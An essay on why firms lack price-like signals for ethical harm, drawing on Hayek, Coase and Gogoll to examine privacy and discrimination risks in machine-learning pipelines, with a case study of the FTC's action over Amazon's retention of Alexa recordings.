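# Why organizations have no price-like signal for ethical harm, and what follows for privacy and discrimination in machine learning

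## How prices, budgets and performance targets carry information

A price-like signal is a figure that condenses scattered information about a cost and reaches decision-makers without anyone having to explain it. The market price of a raw material is the standard example. Companies have rougher versions, such as budgets, performance targets and the charges one department bills to another. Managers use these figures to direct work that no single person could follow in detail, including building machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn their rules from data.

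Building a machine learning system involves many small technical choices, such as how long to keep a user's records or which entries to drop from a dataset. Some of these choices harm people by exposing private information or putting a group at a disadvantage. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that organizations have no signal comparable to a price for such harms. An organization may cause them because nobody in it has the relevant facts, because the people who have the facts do not recognize the harm, or because they recognize it but have no reason to act. Prices, where they work, provide both knowledge and a reason to act.

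### Hayek on prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) developed his account of prices as an argument against central planning. The knowledge an economy runs on, he argued, is spread among many people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle this week. Hayek thought such facts could not reach a planning office as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, but that person knows very little about what is happening in the rest of the economy.

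Hayek used the example of tin to show how prices carry information. Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes more expensive. A manufacturer who has heard of neither event uses less tin or switches to a substitute. The extra demand makes the substitute more expensive too, and its users adjust in turn. Almost nobody in this chain needs to know why tin is scarce, only that it has become harder to get relative to the other things they use. Hayek compared producers watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

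Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price because AI data centers need so much storage. A photographer shopping for a backup drive can respond to the higher price by buying a smaller one, without knowing why the price rose.

The price of tin reflects what people elsewhere would give up to have it, rather than a physical property such as weight or melting point, so one number can stand in for thousands of facts. The price also affects behavior, because a manufacturer who ignores it loses money. Hayek's essay emphasizes the information, but the example depends on this financial loss too. A circular about a tin shortage would contain more facts than the price, but it would probably save less tin because manufacturers could ignore it without losing anything.

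Hayek thought people adjust to prices only roughly in the right direction, and less well as prices become more rigid. This limitation matters a good deal for the prices companies set internally.

### Coase on the firm

Prices carry much less of this information inside a company. Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that workers move from one department to another because they are ordered to, not because relative wages have changed. He considered this use of orders in place of prices the distinguishing mark of a firm.

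As a student, Coase wondered why managers ran Western factories, some of them enormous, by plan. His teachers held that prices did all the coordinating an economy needed, and many Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run Russia as one big factory was impossible. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that by the summer of 1932 he had found the answer, which was that using prices has costs. Somebody has to find out what the prices are, negotiate, draw up a contract and settle disputes. An employment contract replaces a long series of such deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, for a certain pay. A firm then tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market, or as much as another firm would spend organizing it.

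Coase said in 1991 that most resources in a modern economy are used inside firms, where administrative decisions determine their use. A firm still receives the signal Hayek described when it buys disks and electricity at market prices, but it has no price for each thing one employee does for another. Some firms deliberately introduce internal prices. Coase's example was a department store, which can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it.

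### Budgets, targets and internal charges

Bidding for floor space is unusual. More often firms rely on a few cruder figures, and each of them registers something different.

Management fixes a budget in advance, so a team that has nearly spent its budget knows that money is scarce. The team does not learn what the money could have earned in another department, which a true price would reflect. Budgets also let departments coordinate their plans when one's investment depends on another's.

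A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a number a company uses to judge a team or a manager, such as the share of deliveries that arrive on time or the share of a model's predictions that are correct. It summarizes performance much as a price summarizes scarcity, but someone chose what it measures. Unlike a price, which can respond to events no one anticipated, a KPI changes only when the thing it measures changes. Work that no KPI measures tends to get lower priority than work that is measured.

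A transfer price is what one unit of an organization charges another for a good or service. CAUL OER Collective's *Decentralisation and Transfer Pricing* describes transfer prices as artificial prices that do for divisions roughly what market prices do for independent firms. OpenStax's accounting textbook chapter *Describe the Effects of Various Decisions on Performance Evaluation of Responsibility Centers* gives the example of a soft-drink company whose blending department sells drink mix to its bottling department. The sale and purchase cancel out for the company as a whole, but they affect the two managers because each answers for a separate profit figure and may earn a bonus on it.

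The company can copy the outside market price, start from its own costs, or let the two managers negotiate. Suppose a unit of mix costs 10 dollars in ingredients and other variable costs, and outside customers pay 18. If the blending department has spare capacity, an internal sale costs it only the 10 dollars. If it is already selling everything it can make, each internal unit also costs it the 8 dollars it would have earned outside, so the right internal price is 18. Like the users of tin in Hayek's example, the bottling manager who sees the price go from 10 to 18 learns that the mix has become valuable elsewhere without needing to know who wants it. As OpenStax notes, however, a firm that copies market prices must still decide when to update them. A transfer price that nobody updates has the same rigidity that worried Hayek.

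Now take a software company in which a storage team charges the other teams 0.02 dollars per gigabyte a month. The figure is realistic, since a billing example in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* uses the same rate. A product team that keeps a million gigabytes of user data pays

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 dollars a month,

or 240,000 dollars a year. Suppose half the charge pays for disks, and the price of disks doubles. To cover its costs the storage team eventually has to charge 0.03 dollars, and the product team's bill rises to 30,000. The product manager looks for old files to delete. News about the demand for disks has passed through a supplier and an internal invoice and changed what someone does, without that person having heard it.

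The storage charge covers disks and power, but not harm to the people whose data the team keeps. A gigabyte of weather readings costs the same as a gigabyte of records showing where individuals spent each night. The charge gives teams a reason to delete data, which will sometimes protect someone, but that incentive is proportional to the data's size. The names and diagnoses of a million patients, at a kilobyte each, fit into one gigabyte and cost two cents a month to keep. Deleting them safely might take an engineer an afternoon, so keeping them is the sensible choice based on the figures the product manager sees.

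Internal accounts can also leave out costs to colleagues. The lecture slides *Transfer Pricing and Responsibility Accounting* give the example of a restaurant whose lunch shift persuades management to buy extra dishes, fires its dishwashers and leaves the mess for the dinner shift. The dinner shift will complain, and the owner, who pays for both shifts, has reason to listen. In another example, a university program stores supplies in a shared stairwell, blocking the fire escape, because the stairwell is not among its costs. But unlike the restaurant owner's accounts, which cover both shifts, the program's accounts do not include the danger to people on the floors above.

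### Externalities

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. It falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from the price. Helbling's *Externalities* uses the usual example, pollution. A factory owner weighs wages, materials and sales, but not the harm that smoke does to the neighbors. The factory's goods are therefore too cheap, and it makes too many of them.

Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a year before the tin essay. He wrote that the price system becomes ineffective when the damage a use of property does to others "cannot be effectively charged to the owner". He gave deforestation and factory smoke and noise as examples, and said that in such cases people must find some substitute for regulation by price.

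Economists have proposed two ways to make decisions account for the missing cost. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Coase replied in 1960 that the parties could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. For example, a landlord could pay a factory to cut its smoke. Helbling writes that such bargaining requires well-defined property rights, low transaction costs and equally well-informed parties. When a company stores someone's location history, often none of these conditions is met. That person may not know the company still holds the data, may have no enforceable right to it, and would spend more on a lawyer than the harm to one individual is worth.

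Coase said in the 1991 lecture that people on a market trade rights to perform certain actions, and the law decides who has which rights. Market prices therefore also omit harm to people with no enforceable claim. If the software company closed its storage team and rented space from an outside provider, it would pay a market price instead of an internal charge, but that price would also omit harm to the people in the records. Where the law gives those people a claim, and they can find out that they have been harmed, the harm starts to cost the company money.

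### Where harm enters a machine-learning pipeline

A machine-learning pipeline runs from collecting and storing data, through filtering it, filling gaps, labelling it and training a model, to deploying the system for people to use. Different engineers usually handle different steps, for example when a company builds a model to rank job applicants. The textbook chapter *Responsible Engineering* stresses that a few lines of code can have important consequences when they change how a team cleans its data, what a model optimizes or how a screen presents the results.

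A company building a system to rank job applicants starts by collecting past applications. This creates a privacy risk if the form collects information the ranking does not need. It also creates a risk of discrimination, because harmless-looking facts can stand in for sensitive ones. In Gogoll's example, an insurer's software converts addresses into map locations, which brings the ethnic and social make-up of a neighborhood into its risk scores. The engineer in charge sees this as a routine way to enrich the data. An applicant's postcode can bring the same information into a hiring ranking.

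The company then stores the applications and copies them to backups and to caches, which hold temporary copies to make a system faster. One of Gogoll's examples is a cache that keeps data for 72 hours after the system has processed a request to delete it. The developer sees this as a trade-off between speed and storage cost, while an applicant who has asked the company to erase everything would see it as a broken promise.

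Next, code filters out records that it cannot read or that look like errors. If it doesn't report what it removed, nobody notices whose records are missing. A check that rejects foreign phone numbers removes mostly immigrants, so the model learns from a pool of applicants that includes very few of them.

Other records are kept with blanks in them, and their outcome depends on a fallback rule, which is what a system does automatically when data is missing or a step fails. Suppose the rule enters a zero whenever an applicant leaves "years in current job" empty. Someone who leaves it empty because they are returning to work after raising children then looks like someone who doesn't stay in jobs, and they will probably never see the zero the system entered.

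Labelling means attaching to each example the answer the model should learn to give. The cheapest label in this case is whether the company hired the person. If its past managers preferred men, the labels contain that preference, and a model that reproduces them faithfully may reject most women. *Responsible Engineering* also describes this danger. If the company pays people to label the applications by hand, those people read them, which again raises the issue of privacy.

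During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The loss is usually an average, which can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a model errs on 20 percent of a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants, and on 4 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 4.8 percent, so a team whose KPI is accuracy can report a figure above 95 percent. Training can also harm privacy, because some models memorize pieces of their training data and later reproduce them.

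When the company deploys the system, it decides what recruiters see. If the screen lists only the top ten candidates, a tiny difference in score between the tenth and the eleventh determines who gets an interview. Engineers will also want detailed logs to trace faults. Keeping these logs is good practice, but they also record what each person did, and someone may later use that record for another purpose.

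In most of these steps, nobody intends to treat anyone worse. In American law, the resulting discrimination is called disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, more than others. Suppose the finished system passes over anyone with more than a year's gap in employment, and that 60 of every 100 men meet this requirement but only 30 of every 100 women do. The rule does not mention sex, and an engineer reading the code would find nothing wrong with it. The company can detect the effect only by comparing outcomes for men and women, but it may have chosen not to ask about sex in order to protect privacy.

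## The argument that ethical harm sends no comparable signal

A screening rule that passes over 70 of every 100 women changes nothing in a company's budget. If the company's past managers preferred men, the rule may even raise measured accuracy. Gogoll thinks this is normal in software companies, and he starts from five conditions he finds in Hayek's essay on prices. No single person has all the relevant facts. Many of the facts are local, and some are tacit, meaning people know them from practice but would struggle to state them. The facts keep changing, so an office that collected them would act on outdated information. Prices condense them into figures that strangers can respond to. Prices can do this only with competition and property rights.

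Gogoll holds that the first three conditions describe a software company well. Developers, operators, security staff and support staff each know part of how a running system behaves, and every new release changes it. Hayek was writing about whole economies, but Thornton and Danaher also apply his argument to companies. In *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets*, they examine Google's advertising auction and Uber's surge pricing, and argue that platforms that set prices by algorithm share many of the limitations Hayek saw in central planning.

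The last two conditions do not carry over so easily, because a company has no real market prices inside it. Gogoll grants that budgets, KPIs and transfer prices partly make up for this. A team that wastes disks overruns its budget, and a team that delivers late misses its target, so poor coordination eventually shows up in a figure that somebody reads. He finds no signal for ethical harm, not even one as crude as these. A cache that breaks a privacy promise does not raise a price, and a skewed training set does not appear as a cost, at least until the harm has "materialized externally".

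The paper is theoretical and reports no new data. Gogoll supports the argument with earlier research and hypothetical examples, so its value depends on whether the reasoning holds.

### Four facts a developer might know

Gogoll imagines four developers. One knows that a function for checking incoming data silently drops malformed records. Another knows that a cache keeps user data for 72 hours after a deletion request. A third knows that a filter on the training data left one demographic group underrepresented. The fourth knows that the payment system's fallback rule rounds in the company's favor in unusual cases.

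Whether any of this hurts someone depends on other facts. Losing weather readings probably hurts nobody, but if hospital records are dropped, a doctor may miss an allergy. A 72-hour delay matters little for a list of favorite songs, but a great deal to someone who has deleted an account because a violent former partner knows the password. The developers have what Gogoll calls implementation knowledge, which is knowledge of how the system behaves. Contextual knowledge covers who uses the system, under what conditions and under what law. Product managers and lawyers, who rarely read the code, are more likely to have it.

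Some of these choices improve the company's ordinary figures despite the harm. Gaining half a cent on each of ten million payments adds 50,000 dollars to revenue, and no customer loses enough to complain. The cache makes the service faster, so a manager who watches revenue and loading times will see a small improvement in both.

### Three obstacles

Gogoll calls the resulting state the ethical knowledge gap, in which whoever makes an ethical decision lacks the knowledge it requires, even if the organization as a whole has that knowledge. He attributes the gap to three mechanisms.

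Dispersal is the scattering of facts across roles. Telling developers to report anything with ethical implications assumes that they can already tell which details have them. A large system involves thousands of details like the 72 hours, too many to fit on any reporting form.

Hayek's answer to dispersal was to let the person on the spot decide. Gogoll thinks this fails too, because a developer can have a relevant fact without recognizing its ethical significance, a problem he calls an interpretive deficit. He draws on the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people notice what fits the categories of their work and settle for a description that is good enough to act on. A developer who can describe a cache as "speed against storage cost" has no reason to look for another description. Experience may not help. Senior engineers usually know more about customers and the law, which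 reduces dispersal, but they have also spent many years sorting decisions into engineering categories. Gogoll suggests that this can make it harder to see a decision in other ways, and says that the idea still needs empirical study.

Even if a developer sees the problem and reports it, the report may carry less weight because it crosses a boundary between professional roles, an effect called credibility attenuation. Companies sensibly treat developers as authorities on code and lawyers as authorities on law, since nobody can check everything personally. But a warning that a cache endangers vulnerable users is partly about code and partly about people. Colleagues may treat it as purely technical, pass it to the legal department without the technical reasons behind it, or tell the developer that it isn't a developer's business. A developer who expects any of these responses may decide to say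 nothing.

### An insurer's pricing pipeline

Gogoll illustrates all three mechanisms with an insurance example. A data engineering team builds a pipeline that merges customers' purchase histories, credit scores and addresses into risk profiles, which the insurer uses to set prices. Geocoding, the step that places each address on a map, also attaches census figures for the surrounding block. The engineer knows that these figures correlate strongly with race and income. They give the model a fairly good substitute for a customer's race, which it never receives, so two people with the same history may pay different premiums because of who their neighbors are. Gogoll calls this automated redlining, after the older practice of denying people loans or insurance because of where they live.

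Other people at the insurer have other pieces of the relevant information. The actuaries, who estimate risks, know that the company will use the model for health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid insurers to use race in pricing, and that the law on substitutes for race is unclear. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its commitment to fairness. Management knows that the company ought to avoid substitutes for race, for ethical and reputational reasons. According to Gogoll, a person needs all five pieces of information to see what is wrong.

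That seems too strong. The engineer knows that the census figures track race, and someone who builds a pricing pipeline for an insurer almost certainly knows that it will affect prices. These two facts are enough to suspect discrimination. The advertising makes the company hypocritical and the law may make it liable, but customers would pay the same premiums without either. Dispersal therefore explains less of this case than Gogoll suggests.

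The interpretive deficit explains more. The engineer sees the census figures as routine data enrichment. As far as the team is concerned, they are in the pipeline only because they improve predictions. The engineer may know in general that location can stand in for race and still not connect this with the task at hand.

If the engineer does make the connection and speaks up, Gogoll expects one of several responses. A manager may pass the matter to the lawyers, who do not understand geocoding and advise caution. The modeling team may say that it only builds the model and that the actuaries decide how to use it. Or someone may ask for a disparate impact analysis.

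Gogoll counts this last request as a way of weakening the warning, because it turns an objection to the design into a measurement task. It could also be the most useful response. A comparison of premiums between racial groups would give management one figure that summarizes the problem, which they could understand without an explanation of geocoding. That figure is about as close to a price-like signal as anyone in the story could get, but it would do little good if nobody had to act on a bad result.

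### The gap as a number

Gogoll also states the argument mathematically. For a decision d, let I(d) be the set of relevant implementation facts and X(d) the set of relevant contextual facts. R(d) is the set of ethically relevant relations, each of which pairs a fact from I(d) with a fact from X(d), such as "the cache keeps data for 72 hours" with "the company promises immediate deletion".

A relation is visible if at least one person has access to all the facts it involves, and V(d) is the set of visible relations. Each person a recognizes some of the relations visible to them, a set written Lₐ(d). When a tells a colleague b about one of these, the message has an uptake between 0 and 1, which stands for how seriously b takes it. If the uptake reaches a fixed threshold, the relation joins U(d), the set of relations on which the organization can act. The gap is the share that never gets that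 far:

G(d) = 1 − |U(d)| / |R(d)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. In Gogoll's example, a decision involves ten relevant relations. Six are visible, and people recognize three of those and take one seriously enough for it to shape the decision. The gap is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

From this picture Gogoll draws a strong conclusion. He writes that removing one mechanism while leaving the others in place "produces no net improvement", and he therefore proposes a "translation layer" between developers and decision-makers that would work on all three together. His own formula does not support this. The share of relations that the organization acts on is the product of three rates:

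6/10 × 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/10

Raising any one rate raises the product, as long as the other two stay the same and neither is zero. The table shows how different repairs affect Gogoll's example.

| Change | Visible | Recognized | Acted on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Someone can see every relation | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| People recognize all they can see | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
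| The company acts on all that people recognize | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Both of the last two | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |

If training doubles recognition from three relations to six, and the company still acts on one in three, the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Most of the problem remains, but the training has helped. Gogoll would be right if the company ignored every warning, or if managers who received six warnings instead of three still acted on only one. The second possibility is realistic, but Gogoll offers no evidence on whether it happens.

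He has better support for recommending that companies make several repairs at once. Better recognition alone lowers the gap by 0.1 and better uptake alone by 0.2, while the two together lower it by 0.5. But a company that can afford only one repair should still make it.

The definition of visibility causes a separate difficulty. A relation counts as visible only if one person holds all its facts, so in the model nobody can recognize or raise a relation whose facts are spread among several people. As Gogoll describes it, the insurance case is of this kind, since he spreads its five pieces over five groups. Yet he also describes how the engineer fails to recognize the problem, and how colleagues respond when the engineer does recognize it. In the model, neither could happen unless the engineer had first learned what the actuaries and lawyers know. People also commonly discover problems in conversation,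 when two of them each contribute half of the answer. The model can represent this only if we assume that one has first told the other all the facts.

G could not serve as the missing signal either. It gives every relation the same weight, so a rounding error counts as much as racial discrimination in health insurance. A company would also need a complete list of the ethically relevant relations in a decision to calculate G, and having that list would already remove much of the problem.

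### Prices omit harm as well

In 2014 British customers of the clothing chain Primark found messages stitched into clothes they had bought, including one about "degrading sweatshop conditions". The philosopher Lisa Herzog tells this story in *The epistemic division of labour in markets* (2019) to show how little information a price conveys. The clothes had changed hands many times on their way to Europe, and each buyer knew the price. But the price contained no information about how the workers lived, even though a factory collapse in Bangladesh had killed more than 1,100 garment workers the year before.

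Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, argues more generally that a price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything. Hayek thought it keeps only the most essential information, but what counts as essential is open to political dispute. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbor can see how the hens live, but a supermarket customer cannot, and a label such as "free range" may not help much.

This weakens the contrast that Gogoll starts from. The market price of rented storage omits the harm just as an internal charge does, so the lack of prices inside firms cannot be why the harm is hidden. Herzog thinks markets often rely on other sources for the information that prices omit, such as reputation, product reviews and conversations between people in the same trade. Companies might likewise do better to look for other sources of information than to imitate a price.

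Reamer also observes that the knowledge in Hayek's own examples, such as where to find surplus stock, is local but easy to put into words. Thornton and Danaher read Hayek differently and count tacitness among the main properties of the knowledge he meant. Gogoll relies on tacit knowledge too, but each of his four developers knows something that could be written in a short note. They mostly don't share it because they don't know which of the many things they know to report. A company that asks about specific risks, such as what happens to data after a deletion request, could therefore learn facts that a general appeal would miss.

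### Fines, lawsuits and lost customers

Ethical harm sometimes costs an organization money, when regulators impose fines, victims sue or customers leave. Gogoll allows for this with a qualification about harm that has materialized externally. Herzog notes that buyers who cannot judge quality in advance prefer sellers they trust, which gives sellers a reason to protect their reputation.

These signals are much worse than the price of tin. They arrive after the damage, and only if someone outside the company finds out what happened, which is unlikely with a fallback rule or a cache. A fine also falls on the whole company, so the team that chose the 72 hours may never hear of it.

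A company could try to anticipate the cost. Suppose its lawyers believe that the cache has a 2 percent chance each year of leading to a fine of 5 million dollars. The expected cost is

0.02 × 5,000,000 = 100,000 dollars a year,

and management could charge that amount to the team, just as it charges for storage. But the lawyers can make the estimate only if someone tells them about the cache, which brings back the problem of dispersal. The charge would also reflect the risk to the company rather than the harm to users. If the chance of a fine were one in a million, the same harm would cost the team five dollars.

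Gogoll might answer that such a charge would not arise spontaneously, because somebody has to invent it and keep it up to date. His argument relies heavily on the claim that no process gathers ethical information spontaneously. But managers also have to invent budgets and KPIs, so spontaneity does not distinguish efficiency from ethics inside a firm. Some companies have invented internal fees for their carbon emissions, which harm outsiders too.

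A better explanation of the difference is who bears the loss. A company with badly chosen efficiency targets loses money, and its bank balance falls whether or not anyone measures the cause, but a company with no target for privacy harm loses nothing until an outsider can make it pay. Knowledge about wasted disk space is just as scattered as knowledge about caches, but the company pays for the disks. So Gogoll seems to be right that a signal is missing, but it is missing mainly for the reason economists give for pollution, which is that the harm falls on someone else.

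### Incentives as the rival explanation

Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies incentives inside firms, starts from a similar idea. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose effort or information the principal cannot fully observe. The principal looks for a contract or form of monitoring that makes the agent act in the principal's interest.

Gogoll sets this theory aside for three reasons. It assumes that one side knows what the other does not, but in a software company everyone knows something different. It attributes the problem to conflicting motives, but ethical problems persist even when the developer is willing to speak and the manager is willing to listen. It also assumes that people can hand over information if the contract is right, but some knowledge is tacit.

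The second reason works only against a narrow version of the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, not all of which the employer can measure. Such workers can neglect the unmeasured duties without lying or hiding anything. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. In another example, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces but neglect the machines.

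In the main version of their model, how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention it takes, however the worker divides it between tasks. An hour on a rewarded task is then as tiring as an hour on an unrewarded one but pays better, so a stronger reward draws attention away from the unrewarded task. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work well.

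The same reasoning applies to an engineer whose bonus depends on a model's accuracy. Checking whose records the data filter removes takes time away from improving accuracy. The engineer may care about fairness, and may even suspect a problem with the filter, but never get around to looking. Sharpening the accuracy target would make this worse. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his work as a move from narrow models of performance pay to this broader view, which also covers the non-financial ways firms direct their employees. Gogoll objects mostly to the older models.

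The multitask theory also has some evidence, though from outside software. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when part of a salesperson's performance was hard to measure. Their model predicts this, because a company can limit how its employees spend their time and doesn't have to rely on commissions.

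In his insurance story, Gogoll assumes that management wants to avoid substitutes for race, so he only has to explain why management does not find out about them. But the census figures improve the predictions, and an insurer that removed them might lose money. A real insurer could learn everything in the story and still decide to leave the pipeline as it is.

Incentives may also cause ignorance. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), an earlier piece on organizations, Herzog wrote that conflicts of interest invite secrecy and that hierarchy distorts what people pass on, so that "the boss only gets the good news". Gogoll's account of attenuation includes developers who stay silent because they expect to be punished or ignored. This knowledge gap exists because speaking up carries a risk for developers and brings them no reward.

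The two explanations predict different responses once the company learns of a problem. If the company lacked only knowledge, a product manager who hears about the cache will have it fixed, but if it lacked a reason to act, the manager will give the repair low priority. Gogoll cites interview studies in which practitioners often know about ethical problems but have no way to act on them, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. His examples probably do not all have the same explanation. Nobody gains from silently dropped records, so ignorance is a plausible reason for them. It is less plausible for the rounding rule and the census figures, because a fully informed company would still make money from both.

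### Whether rights should have a price

Some philosophers would doubt that a figure for ethical harm makes sense, though the argument so far has assumed that one would be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better career, but it does not seem to.

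The same test applies to software. Suppose one design is fast but keeps deleted data for 72 hours, while another is slower but deletes data at once. Someone may find neither better overall, and still find neither better after the first design becomes a few milliseconds faster. A price-like signal for privacy would require a definite number of milliseconds at which the answer changes. If no such number exists, better communication between engineers and managers will not produce one. This would be a deeper reason for the missing signal than any Gogoll gives, although he remarks that ethical deliberation has no straightforward currency.

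Raz also argued that refusing to put a price on some things is part of valuing them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On his view, someone who thinks companionship can be weighed against money is not capable of companionship. Privacy might be similar. A company that asks how much money would justify breaking a promise to its users may already have stopped treating it as a promise.

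Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replied that refusing a trade does not show that the two things cannot be compared. Someone who judges that a friendship is worth more than a dollar has compared the two, and is no worse a friend for it. Chang thinks people who indignantly refuse such offers are making an emphatic comparison. She also points to decisions that somebody has to make, such as Ford's choice between designs for its Pinto car if one design saves $100 million but makes deaths significantly more likely. If lives and money were incomparable, Ford would still have to choose, but it could not justify its choice by comparing them.

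More permissive theories of rational choice allow a person to pick any option that is not worse than the others. If privacy and profit are incommensurable, then neither a more private design nor a more profitable one is worse, and a company may choose the profitable one every time.

Raz himself noted that people treat direct and indirect trades differently. Many would refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, yet would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Technical decisions are nearly always indirect trades. A developer with limited hours has to decide how many to devote to deletion, but nobody offers the developer money to violate a user's privacy.

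The objection is most convincing against an exchange rate that lets enough speed or revenue make up for any breach. A company can instead treat deleting records on time as an obligation to its users, however much it could earn by delaying. It would still need to know whether it was meeting that obligation, and a daily count of records past their deletion date would be enough to tell.

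## Amazon's retention of children's voice recordings

Amazon told users of Alexa, its voice assistant, that they could delete their recordings at any time. In May 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The government alleged that Amazon had often deleted one copy of the data and kept another. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

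### An indefinite default

People mostly talk to Alexa through the Echo, a speaker that starts recording when it detects a wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon saves each request as an audio file and a written transcript. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), the default settings kept both forever, even if the user had stopped using the account years earlier.

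In May 2018, Amazon released a children's Echo for about $70. By the time of the lawsuit, more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their names, birth dates and genders. Amazon linked each child's recordings to their profile. The COPPA Rule, a federal rule on children's online privacy, lets a company keep a child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected the data.

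Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer children's requests, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever.

Amazon's strongest reason to keep children's voice recordings was to improve speech recognition. Children's accents and speech patterns differ from those of adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, which also benefits them. But once Alexa has told a child a joke, the recording of the request is of little further use to the child, though it may be useful for training for years. An engineer judged on recognition errors would see deletion as a loss of data and would have no figure for what the family gained from it.

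### Copies that survived deletion

The government alleged that, until mid-2019, Amazon responded to deletion requests by erasing the audio but keeping the transcript in other data stores, where it could still use the text to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the user's screen. Text takes up so little space that even an internal charge for storage would hardly have drawn a manager's attention to the transcripts.

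Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it. Many did not work on Alexa products. Amazon's own policy prohibited giving staff more access to sensitive data than their jobs required.

The most detailed allegations concern location data, which the Alexa app collects to answer questions about the weather or nearby restaurants, for example. Amazon kept some of this data in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach, and employees regularly used the data to improve Alexa. The company discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly marked it as corrected that October. It found in April 2019 that the fix had not worked and took corrective action that September. It found more deletion errors that same month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022.

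Faults like this are easy to create, because a deletion command reaches a copy only if someone has written the code to pass it on. After the case, the FTC advised other businesses to delete files from backups and separate databases as well. A daily count of records past their deletion date would have missed Amazon's extra copies if it covered only the main database. Someone has to keep a list of every place the data goes and update it whenever a colleague adds another.

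### What Amazon knew

Amazon discovered the location fault twice before taking effective action, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain it. A lack of knowledge does fit the six months from October 2018 to April 2019, when the company apparently believed it had solved the problem and had no test of whether the fix worked. But someone at Amazon knew about the fault for the eight months before that period and the five months after it.

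A thirteen-month delay does not prove indifference, since fixing deletion across a large system can be slow. But Amazon could have stopped using the data in the meantime and told the affected users. The government alleged that it never told them.

The complaint treats Amazon as a single actor and does not identify who made each discovery. An engineer may have reported the fault to managers who did not take the report seriously, or the managers may have understood it and had other priorities. Gogoll points out that what an experienced engineer knows about a system often exists only in that person's head, so the company loses it when the engineer leaves. He also cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that splitting a system into modules encourages engineers to treat a harm as another team's responsibility. Either problem could help explain why a company discovers the same fault more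 than once.

It is harder to argue that nobody recognized the problem. Amazon had publicly promised that users could delete their location data, so anyone who learned that the data remained after a deletion request could see that the company was breaking its promise. Staff may still have thought of it as a bug, and engineers fix bugs without notifying customers. That would be a limited interpretive deficit, but embarrassment about admitting the fault would explain equally well why customers weren't told.

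The dates of the repairs suggest that incentives mattered. Around the middle of 2019, Amazon stopped keeping transcripts after deletion requests. The FTC sent the company its first formal demand for information about July. By the end of September, Amazon had acted on the location fault and added an option to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, though it kept indefinite retention as the default. Excessive staff access also ended that month. Some of this work may have begun before the FTC's demand arrived, but several problems that had lasted a year or more ended within a few months of each other, around the time it did.

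Amazon's defenders could argue that the repeated discoveries show its audits worked. The company says it continuously audits its deletion controls, and it would have found nothing if it had never checked. On that reading, the failure came between finding a fault and repairing it, when more knowledge would have done little to help.

Amazon chose to keep children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, knew what the setting did and defended it as useful to parents, so the choice can be explained without hidden facts. Amazon and the government disagreed about whether that usefulness justified keeping the recordings.

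### The penalty and Amazon's reply

Under the settlement Amazon paid a civil penalty of 25 million dollars. The complaint put its annual revenue above 380 billion, which is about 723,000 dollars a minute, so the penalty equaled

25,000,000 / 723,000 ≈ 35 minutes of sales.

The penalty also came to about 31 dollars per child profile, less than half the price of the children's speaker. Revenue is not profit, so a fairer test would compare the penalty with what Amazon gained by keeping the data, but the government gave no figure for that gain.

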